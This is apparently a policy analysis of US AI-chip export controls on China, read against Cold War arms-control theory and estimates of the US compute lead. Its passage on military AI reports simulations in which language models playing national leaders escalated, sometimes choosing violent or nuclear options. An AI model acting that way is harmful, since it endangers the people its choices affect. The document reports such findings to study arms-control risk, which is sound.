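The January 2026 rule defines China's access to AI chips by reference to the United States. It sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for case-by-case review, which is above Nvidia's H200 (about the same TPP as the H100) and below the B200 (36,000 TPP). Exporters can therefore get case-by-case review for sales of the older generation to China, but sales of the newer one still face a presumption of denial.

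The other limit caps shipments to China at half of those to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. American purchases raise China's allowance, which stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. The rule limits China's shipments relative to America's without setting a maximum total.

To protect American customers, the Federal Register text also requires the exporter to certify that the product is in sufficient supply in the United States, and that making it for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Independent testing checks that the chips perform as described and can catch one that is more powerful than the seller claims, but nobody tests the AI models that customers train on the chips.

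Still, this rule ties access to the buyer's conduct more than the earlier ones did. A Chinese buyer must show that it has adequate security procedures, and Baker McKenzie (2026) lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. A company that lets unknown customers use its chips could lose access to them, while a more careful rival could keep buying. These conditions concern who uses the chips, and officials could in principle add others on how a laboratory develops AI.

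The rule can be seen as a small step towards mutual limits, because a Chinese company accepts checks and receives chips in return. Selling the chips also narrows the gap between the two countries, which might reduce Beijing's fear of falling behind. But the conditions bind private buyers, not the Chinese government, and American companies accept no checks on their own AI in exchange. The rule may also have been weakly enforced. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressured staff to speed up approvals. If they are right, case-by-case review was less demanding than the written rule suggests.

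### The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

In a June 2026 letter, the US government imposed controls on access to the most capable models of Anthropic, an American AI developer. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Because the letter applied to an American company's own AI, it came closer to limiting the United States than any chip threshold does. But controlling who may use a model does not limit how capable the company may make the next one.

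The choice of models the letter covered can't show its purpose, because an American company's most capable models are likely to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable to a competitor. The conditions for access are better evidence. If officials wanted to stop people from using the models to attack computer networks or build weapons, they would have reason to refuse untrustworthy users in any country, including the United States, and to admit careful ones abroad. If they wanted to protect a lead, a user's nationality would matter more to them than how careful the user was.

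### The November 2026 rule

The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to computing power for companies based in China, any other arms-embargoed country or Macau. A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will exceed the limit. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies.

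For large amounts of compute, the new rule reverses the position on renting that BIS took in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule, because the agency had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power. The bill passed the House but has not become law.

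#### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s. The H200 gives the same result.

Some press reports give a figure of about 330 chips, which comes from the same calculation for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 is about 333). Both figures are correct because the rule limits total computing power, and the number of chips needed to reach that limit depends on how powerful each one is. If a future chip had a TPP of 100,000, 120 of them would reach the threshold.

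The new limit is very low if danger is judged by the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling models, which was 10^26 operations. At full speed, 750 H100s perform about 7.4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need more than four years to reach that threshold. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much compute without a licence, as a low-volume order.

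A smaller cluster can still produce a strong model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in under two months. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster had about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the new threshold. An official who wanted to stop such training runs and leave some margin for better algorithms might choose a number near 12 million. If that was the reasoning, the threshold has some connection with capability, but it applies only to companies from certain countries. A French company that rented the same cluster to train the same model for itself would not trigger it.

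The rule also adds up chips across "linked" data centres, which work together as one system. This matters for training, because chips training a model together must exchange results constantly. As written, the rule would let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres and use them to answer customers' requests, since each request needs only a few chips. The rule therefore restricts training new models more than running finished ones.

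#### Checking the customers

Suppliers have to find out who will use the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain information about a data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether people in China or the other listed countries own or control them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The control also covers a customer from outside these countries that trains models for a Chinese company, so a Chinese laboratory cannot avoid it just by using a middleman.

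Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS will judge applications case by case, so on paper a Chinese company might get permission to rent Blackwell chips that it could not buy under the January rule. The November rule mainly closes the difference between buying and renting, and neither is banned outright.

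#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to compute used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks or suggests products in an online shop or videos in an app. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so the chips would lose it if a company also used them to run a chatbot.

A policy meant only to limit China's total stock of compute would not include this exception, because an online shop's chips could later train a model. BIS distinguished a fairly harmless use from others and trusted reporting to maintain the distinction, though Sullivan had said there was no meaningful way to enforce one of that kind. The exemption also protects a large amount of ordinary business for foreign data centres and American chipmakers, which may explain it better than any judgement about safety.

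#### The five added countries

The rule separately requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer uses the chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary may add more countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the National Law Review summary mentions only those five countries.

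Buyers based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends monthly reports that name the parties, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. For other applications, BIS will consider how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia could therefore earn easier access by improving its controls, but China as a country has no equivalent route.

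#### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The same document formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It removes the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special data-centre status with its security conditions, but keeps US jurisdiction over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. BIS had not enforced the Diffusion Rule, so rescinding it changed nothing immediately for data-centre operators. But the rule contained the only general US control on advanced model weights, and its replacement regulates where computing power goes and for whom.

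The November rule does have some effect on shared dangers. The arms-embargoed group includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, so their companies also lose easy access to large clusters. The customer checks may reveal other suspicious users, and the monthly reports will help BIS learn where large numbers of chips are. Inspectors enforcing a mutual limit would need similar records, but for now the reports go only to BIS. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

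### The results

| Rule | Limits the US too? | What sets the threshold? | Can China earn relief? | Information for both sides? | Reaches third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds | No | Power of each chip, first set near the best then on sale | No | No | Partly, through embargoed countries |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Only where some US firms build abroad | Training compute for models; national allocations for chips | No, but others could | No | Yes |
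| January 2026 H200 rule | No | Chip generation and a share of US sales | Partly, buyer by buyer | No | Partly, through customer checks |
| November 2026 rule | No | Amount of compute, for certain nationalities | Partly, by licence or type of use | No, only for BIS | Partly, through embargoed countries and customer checks |

The June letter is missing because the answers depend on its conditions for access.

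The test is somewhat unfair to BIS. An export-control agency regulates what leaves the country, so it could not cap training by American companies in the United States. It also would not normally share its records with a rival. The answers about limits on the United States and about shared information therefore reflect the nature of export controls more than the motives of the officials using them. The government would have to set such limits through other laws or an agreement with Beijing.

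The question about relief is a fairer test, because BIS can write conditions on conduct. In 2025 it wrote them for companies in most of the world, and in January 2026 it wrote a few for Chinese buyers, covering supply, resale and access to the chips. BIS has never offered a Chinese laboratory better access in return for testing its models for dangerous abilities or securing them against theft. That would be an obvious condition to try if the aim were to reduce shared risk.

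### What Congress and BIS have done since

Congress is moving towards tighter controls. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include three bills in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last congressional leader whose approval the bills needed. They had not become law at the time of the report, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

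The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. That might settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority. Because the ban covers a generation of chips, it serves relative advantage more clearly than any safety goal. The time limit could bring back a kind of sliding scale, because if Congress let the ban lapse, China might become eligible for Blackwells once American companies had moved on to newer chips. Nvidia is already selling the next generation, Vera Rubin.

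The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines. It would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and would then direct the administration to apply controls abroad. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current text would allow this with US permission.

The Chip Security Act would do the most to reduce shared risk, though its sponsors want it to stop smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud-computing customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits. Technology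 like this could help verify a limit on both countries, but only if Americans allowed similar tracking of their own chips and both governments trusted the software.

BIS has also suspended a control when Washington wanted something from Beijing. In September 2025 it extended restrictions to affiliates of some companies on its lists. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce at the end of October, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Policy Risk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that the agency has since extended the suspension. So China can win relief from some controls, but in this case it did so through trade bargaining that had nothing to do with the safety of its AI.

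The January rule remains in force, but Nvidia has stopped selling chips under it. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang returned as chief executive later that month, and by early December there was no report that shipments had resumed.

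Nvidia's sales of these products to China had reached $2.4 billion in the quarter ending on 25 October. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Their combined computing power is nearly 800 times the threshold at which the November rule applies. Washington had approved the sales, but China's import restrictions were keeping the chips out of its data centres.

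## What did Cold War theorists say arms control was for, and do chip controls fit?

The scholars who founded the study of arms control around 1960 wanted to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to spend less on preparing for it. US chip controls do little to limit destruction or save money. Whether they make war less likely depends on what would start a war between the United States and China. American officials also wanted arms control to give them an advantage over the Soviet Union, though usually in private, and the chip controls look more like an attempt at that. But Washington could limit Soviet weapons only through agreements that also limited its own, whereas it can restrict China's access to chips without accepting any limits itself.

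### The aims set out in 1961

In the 1950s most Americans saw disarmament and military policy as opposites. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the two could serve the same ends. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists their aims as avoiding a war neither side wants, minimising the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that happens. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. He also wanted to prevent war and free the resources spent on weapons, but he had a moral aim too, because he thought preparing for war was wrong.

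These aims assume that enemies can have interests in common. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that Schelling and Halperin thought Washington and Moscow had strong reasons to cooperate even in military policy, where everyone expected them to be most opposed. Schelling's essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) gives some of these reasons. Both countries wanted to avoid false alarms, to keep a third country from dragging them into a war, and to reduce the advantage of striking first. They did not have to trust each other, and Schelling compared them to ancient rulers who exchanged hostages while hating one another.

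Schelling also thought that arms control might call for more weapons, or different ones, and might even cost more than it saved. He didn't think it needed a treaty. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything or inspecting each other. Each presumably expected the other to resume testing if it did, so Schelling counted the pause as arms control.

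By that standard, a government can practise arms control on its own initiative, as long as each side's restraint depends on the other's. The chip controls don't fit, because Washington neither offers to lift them in return for Chinese restraint nor limits itself. Bauer uses a broader definition in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, counting restrictions on weapons transfers as arms control, which would cover an export ban on chips if chips were weapons.

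Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the military had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. Thirty years later he argued that arms control should concentrate on saving money, because a Soviet-American war had become very unlikely and nobody could limit the destruction if one came. Jervis thought this argument had considerable merit, but he added that arms control may have helped to make war as unlikely as Brodie believed.

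### Stability in a crisis and in an arms race

Most theorists cared more about preventing war and looked for ways to achieve strategic stability. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) divides this into crisis stability, meaning that neither side has much incentive to strike first when tension is high, and arms-race stability, meaning that neither has much incentive to compete in building weapons.

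A crisis can turn into a war that neither side wants if each fears that the other is about to attack. Suppose a government values continued peace at *P*, a war in which it strikes first at *F*, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at *S*. It thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy will attack. Waiting is then worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*P* on average, so the government does better by striking if

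*p* > (*P* − *F*) ÷ (*P* − *S*).

Suppose peace is worth 0 to the government, striking first −60 and suffering the first strike −100. The government gains by attacking if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. Now suppose both sides hide their missiles in submarines, so that striking first hardly helps and its value falls to −90. The government then gains by attacking only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90% likely.

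Arms controllers therefore wanted each side's nuclear forces to be hard to destroy. Strangely, this led them to conclude that weapons aimed at cities were safer than weapons aimed at missiles, because nobody could gain by striking cities first. They also distrusted missile defences, because a country that could destroy most of its enemy's missiles and shoot down the rest might be tempted to strike first.

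Jervis objected that the standard theory looked at the gap between *F* and *S* and neglected *P*. A government that expects its position to get much worse has less reason to preserve the peace. In the example, if peace is worth −40 instead of 0, and striking first is still worth −60, the threshold drops from 60% to 33%. If peace is worth less than −60, the government gains by attacking even if it is sure that the enemy won't. Jervis also found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began. He thought most wars were caused by political conflicts, which arms control can do little about.

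### Disarmament, stability and advantage

American officials did not simply apply Schelling's ideas. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) finds that governments have pursued arms control for three purposes, each of which makes sense under a particular view of what causes war. The table adds what each purpose might mean for AI chips.

| Main cause of war | Purpose of arms control | Cold War example | Possible equivalent for chips |
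|---|---|---|---|
| Groups and cultures that promote war | Disarmament | Abolishing nuclear weapons in stages | Less compute for military AI everywhere |
| Weapons that reward attacking | Stability | Limiting missile defences | Limits on AI that threatens either side's nuclear forces |
| Aggressive states | Advantage | Limiting the technology in which Moscow would gain most | Denying China advanced chips |

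Maurer thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the pursuit of advantage as merely cynical. If some states are much more likely than others to start wars, peaceful states can prevent war by staying stronger. An American official could therefore seek an advantage over China for the sake of peace. But scholars disagree about which states are prone to war, and about how much being stronger adds to deterrence when both sides have nuclear weapons.

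In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, US officials combined these purposes. The first round, SALT I, ended in 1972 with limits on offensive missiles and a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. The public case for SALT I emphasised stability. *Overselling and Underperforming*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank critical of arms control, quotes the Nixon administration's claim that SALT I would bring "a more stable strategic balance". In private, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

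According to Maurer, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought America could win a competition in ABMs because its lead in precision manufacturing, electronics and digital computing would let it build a far better system than the Soviets could. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with about a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to ban ABMs because they thought any deployment would upset the strategic balance.

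Opposition in Congress changed the Pentagon's position. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their dozen sites and began to support strict limits, which would at least limit the Soviets to the number of sites Congress would fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and Moscow accepted the idea in principle. When senators later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon tried to change the offer to four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equality, and Nixon and Kissinger gave way. The final treaty allowed each side two sites, and the two governments later cut this to one.

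Laird and Packard still got some of what they wanted. The treaty allowed testing at agreed sites and research on new kinds of defence, and it let either party withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Smith and Rogers could see the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while the Pentagon could see it as a way to delay Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. The United States withdrew in 2002, thirty years after signing.

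Laird and Packard's aim was close to that of the chip controls, and they had a similar American strength in mind. But the Soviet Union could refuse a bad bargain, and the two sides ended up with the same limit. Washington doesn't need China's consent to deny it chips, so it has no need to offer equality. American developers also face no equivalent of the Senate vote. If domestic opposition to data centres limited how much compute they could build, people who want a large lead might start to favour a mutual cap, much as Laird and Packard did.

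### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the US government, thought arms control could not do what its supporters hoped. In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a tribute to Gray, his colleague Payne (2020) quotes his verdict that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Gray called this the arms control paradox. Hostile countries need limits on their weapons, but their hostility prevents them from agreeing on any that matter. If relations improve, they can agree easily but have little need to.

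In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) also rejected the common belief that American weapons programmes drove Soviet ones. He argued that Soviet programmes followed five-year plans and the country's own military thinking, and responded more to the overall level of American defence spending than to any single weapon. If Chinese AI policy works in a similar way, relaxing the chip controls would not lead Beijing to slow down, and the controls would not be responsible for much of China's effort to make its own chips.

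Dodge (2026) restates this case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. She notes that after the Cold War the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads and delayed modernising its forces, while China greatly increased its military spending and launched a large nuclear build-up. She also argues that America's adversaries break agreements when it suits them. The Chinese build-up is good evidence that rivals do not always reward unilateral restraint, but weaker evidence about mutual limits, since China had not agreed to match American restraint.

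Gray's account of the ABM Treaty fits his paradox poorly. He wrote that the treaty closed off a contest in which the Soviet Union was almost a decade behind. If he was right, two hostile governments agreed on something very important, even though he thought it helped the wrong side. Jervis gives the older example of enemies in the Second World War refraining from using poison gas. But he also conceded that arms control made unprecedented progress only when the Soviet Union liberalised under Mikhail Gorbachev, which supports Gray's view that politics matters more than technical bargaining.

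Chip denial avoids the "impossible" part of the paradox because it does not need China's consent, so someone persuaded by Gray might prefer it to a negotiated limit. That does not settle whether denial makes war less likely or only makes the United States stronger.

### Does denial make war less likely?

The answer depends on which theory of war is correct. If the main danger is that China will attack Taiwan because it expects to win, denying it chips could help. Slower progress in Chinese military AI might make Beijing less confident of victory, and better AI in American forces might deter it from attacking.

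If the main danger is that Beijing expects its position to deteriorate, denying it chips could do harm by lowering, in Jervis's terms, the value China places on continued peace. Chinese leaders who believed that AI would decide the balance of power, and that Washington would never let them catch up, would have more reason to act before the gap grew. Sullivan's impression was that Beijing had not decided to go to war over the controls, which is somewhat reassuring, but he also thought Chinese leaders expected to make their own chips. If that expectation explains their restraint, the risk would be greatest if denial worked very well.

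Denying China advanced chips also changes how much each side would lose in a war over Taiwan. TSMC's factories on the island make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war would probably stop them. Chinese companies would share in that loss if they could buy the chips freely. If the controls had already cut them off, the loss would fall mainly on American companies, and the American lead would narrow. This may matter little to Beijing beside the deaths, sanctions and risk of nuclear war that an invasion would bring, but supporters of the controls should still count it as a drawback. Building more factories outside Taiwan would reduce it.

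Denial might also make the United States less likely to start a war. Jervis pointed out that a government satisfied with its position and optimistic about the future has little reason to attack. So the controls could make the United States more patient and China less so. Their overall effect on the risk of war depends on which government is closer to using force, and people who see China as the more aggressive power will judge that effect differently from those who worry about its fear of decline.

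### Does it limit the damage?

Weaker Chinese AI might mean fewer accurate drones and missiles, and therefore fewer American and Taiwanese casualties. Schelling and Halperin had the broader aim of limiting a war's violence for everyone. The chip controls put no limits on American military AI.

Protecting one's own side can also conflict with keeping the peace. Suppose a lead in AI allowed American forces to find China's mobile missile launchers. In a war, destroying them would save American lives. But in a crisis, Chinese commanders might fire their missiles early for fear of losing them. Cold War theorists opposed large, accurate missiles and ABMs for the same reason.

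Military AI might also make a war escalate by mistake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models acted as national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old, and a simulation is a poor guide to how armed forces would use such systems. But a later study of twelve newer models, the latest from early 2025, also found catastrophic behaviour. Chip denial would do little to reduce this danger, because running a finished model in a command centre takes far less compute than training one.

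### Does it cut the cost of competing?

Schelling thought two rivals might save money by jointly giving up things that cancel each other out. If each spends $100 billion to keep up with the other, each could spend $50 billion and stay in the same relative position, as long as the other did too.

Chip denial raises costs instead, partly on purpose. China has to spend more on its own chip industry or on getting around the rules, and American chipmakers lose sales. A supporter might say that a large lead would eventually let the United States spend less, but that would require a goal with an end point, which Sullivan's 2022 formula lacks.

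If Brodie was right that saving money should come first, this is a serious failure. But his argument applies less well to Taiwan, because he assumed that war was very unlikely and that nobody could limit its destruction. A war over Taiwan seems more likely than he thought a Soviet-American war was, and it might stay conventional, so preventing and limiting it matter more than saving money.

### What would striking first mean in AI?

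The nearest counterpart to a nuclear first strike is an attack on a rival's data centres, by hacking, sabotage or missiles. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which a country that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Frontier data centres are large and hard to hide, so they make tempting targets.

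In a nuclear crisis, however, a government strikes first because it fears an attack within hours or days, while a government that sabotages a data centre fears what its rival may be able to do months or years later. Jervis thought arms controllers neglected preventive war of this kind. Making data centres harder to attack would solve only part of the problem, because it would make sabotage less rewarding without making the weaker side less afraid of the future. Protecting them could even be harmful under the malfunction proposal, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage racing.

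Denial does not make American data centres safer from attack. It may make them more valuable targets, because it concentrates the most capable AI in the United States and a few friendly countries. By attacking them, China would set back its main rival while putting less of its own AI at risk of retaliation.

A government could also "strike first" by putting an AI system into service before testing it properly, because it expects its rival to do the same. This would be dangerous even if neither side attacked. Chinese commanders might rush to use whatever they have if they believe their systems are inferior, and American commanders might rush if they think their lead is about to disappear. A larger lead would help only if the country ahead used the extra time for testing.

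### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that the dangers are similar in scale and that the Cold War offers the longest record of hostile great powers checking each other's compliance. They concede that no historical analogy fully captures AI, and they repeat three differences that Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison identified in 2023: private companies lead the development of AI, it is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

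The claim about small laboratories matters most for chips, and it is only partly right. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier AI depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. He calculates that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, while one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI chip supply chain. He admits his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for compute or developers learned to train models across many scattered sites.

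Belfield's proposals suggest that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better Cold War comparison than SALT. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy. In Belfield's version, a country could import advanced chips if an international agency certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would still deny chips to some countries, but they would know how to qualify. The nuclear treaty also commits states with nuclear weapons to pursue disarmament, and the American chip controls have no equivalent.

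#### Chips are civilian goods

An anti-ballistic missile site has only a military use, so civilians lose nothing when it is limited. Companies in almost any industry may want AI chips, so limiting the chips hurts many people who pose no danger and gives businesses on both sides a reason to resist or evade the limits. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but inspectors can measure how much uranium a power station uses and how enriched it is. They would find it much harder to tell what a chip was computing.

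Fujimoto and Benz use the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to illustrate the problem of verification. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish them. There is no comparable test for whether an AI model is dangerous. Counting chips is easier, but it measures what a country could do rather than what it is doing.

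#### A lead may compound

AI systems can help with AI research, so a country with a lead in AI might be able to use it to get further ahead. Nuclear warheads can't help design better ones, and once a country can destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack, extra warheads may add little, though strategists have long disagreed about how little.

Suppose two countries' AI systems have capabilities of 10 and 8, and each system improves every month by 1% for each unit of capability it has. The leader improves by 10% in the first month and the follower by 8%. After six months they are at about 21 and 14, and after a year at about 197 and 47. The leader began 25% ahead and ends the year with more than four times the follower's capability. If both had improved at the same percentage rate, the leader would still be 25% ahead.

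A lead in AI may not compound, because shortages of chips, electricity or new ideas could slow the leader, and the follower could copy its methods. But if governments expect it to compound, the leader will be reluctant to accept any limit and the follower will want one quickly. In the SALT nuclear talks, Washington could agree to equal numbers without fearing that a small difference would soon become decisive.

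#### No agreed state of mutual vulnerability

The theory of nuclear stability described a position in which both countries could stop building more weapons, because each had enough protected weapons to retaliate and neither could gain by attacking. Negotiators could then ask whether a new weapon would upset that balance. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. It might be equal compute, the ability to sabotage each other's data centres, or defences good enough to make a rival's lead harmless. Sabotage is a doubtful substitute for retaliation because nobody knows how long it would delay an AI project, while the damage from a nuclear strike on a city is well understood.

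Even the nuclear powers agreed less than the theory suggests. Gray argued that Soviet planners never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal and built forces to destroy American missiles. He thought arms control could succeed without a shared doctrine, but that it required more common interests than the two sides had. On that view, Washington and Beijing could limit AI without first agreeing on a theory of stability, provided both feared the same outcome enough.

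Some critics think the concept of strategic stability is too narrow. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, blames "unilateralists", who want to maximise national power free of agreements, for eroding support for arms control. It also criticises experts who still discuss arms control only as a technical way to improve stability, arguing that this discourages new ideas about cooperation in an interdependent world where non-state actors have more power. Terrorists with a capable AI model would endanger both the United States and China, and neither country could deter them by threatening the other.

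Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what either side may have. For example, Washington and Beijing could tell each other how they test military AI. This might prevent some accidents and false alarms, but it would not change the chip controls or the American build-up.

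## How large is the US lead over China, and in what?

Between 2022 and mid-2026 the United States received about seven times as much new AI compute as China. In 2026 Nvidia produced roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But the best American models were only about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The lead in using AI across the economy is the hardest to measure, and China may be ahead in some industries.

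Chip controls directly affect compute and chip production, and only through them do they affect models and businesses. A rule can therefore widen the hardware gap a lot while changing the model gap by only a month or two.

### Installed compute

Installed compute is the total computing power of the chips a country already has. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match that performance.

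Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, gives the yearly figures behind this estimate. The American share was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number over the whole period, but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

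An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), counted finished AI supercomputers instead of shipments. It estimated that about 75% of their performance was in the United States and about 15% in China as of March 2025. Those figures are now old and were based on thin data. In the same dataset, China's share grew from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but the researchers could not tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their coverage. The Federal Reserve (2026) made a similar comparison using Epoch AI data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, partly because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

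Both methods count chips by location, but a chip's users may be in another country. A Chinese company training a model in a Malaysian data centre uses compute that counts as Malaysian. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to avoid this problem by adding up all the chips Chinese companies can use, whether domestic, legally imported, smuggled or rented. It puts the total at about an eighth of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. This is somewhat more than Epoch AI's 10%, as expected from a count that includes rentals.

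### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The range is wide because the evidence comes from a limited number of cases in indictments and journalism. Epoch AI used these to estimate how much smuggling had gone undetected.

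The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) used a similar method for 2024 alone. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of 140,000. On those figures, smuggling supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. An official could cite that range to call the controls either a success or a failure.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

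Besides smuggling chips, Chinese customers have got around the controls by renting compute abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI's share for smuggling is much higher, mostly because its total leaves out compute rented abroad. If rentals make up a quarter of the total, Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents fall from a third of China's compute to about a quarter.

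King (2026) suggested in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that rentals might be larger still, calculating that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60% to China's own. The calculation shows how much Chinese companies could have rented, not how much they did.

Letting in all 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would also add nearly a third to the AI computing power inside China. The stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million in the country at the end of 2025. Some H200s have already entered. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays Reuters' finding that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

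### Yearly chip production

Installed compute includes chips that China bought before the controls tightened and chips it later smuggled in or bought legally. Annual production indicates how much compute China could add each year if it could no longer buy or smuggle in foreign chips.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's chips would therefore have roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

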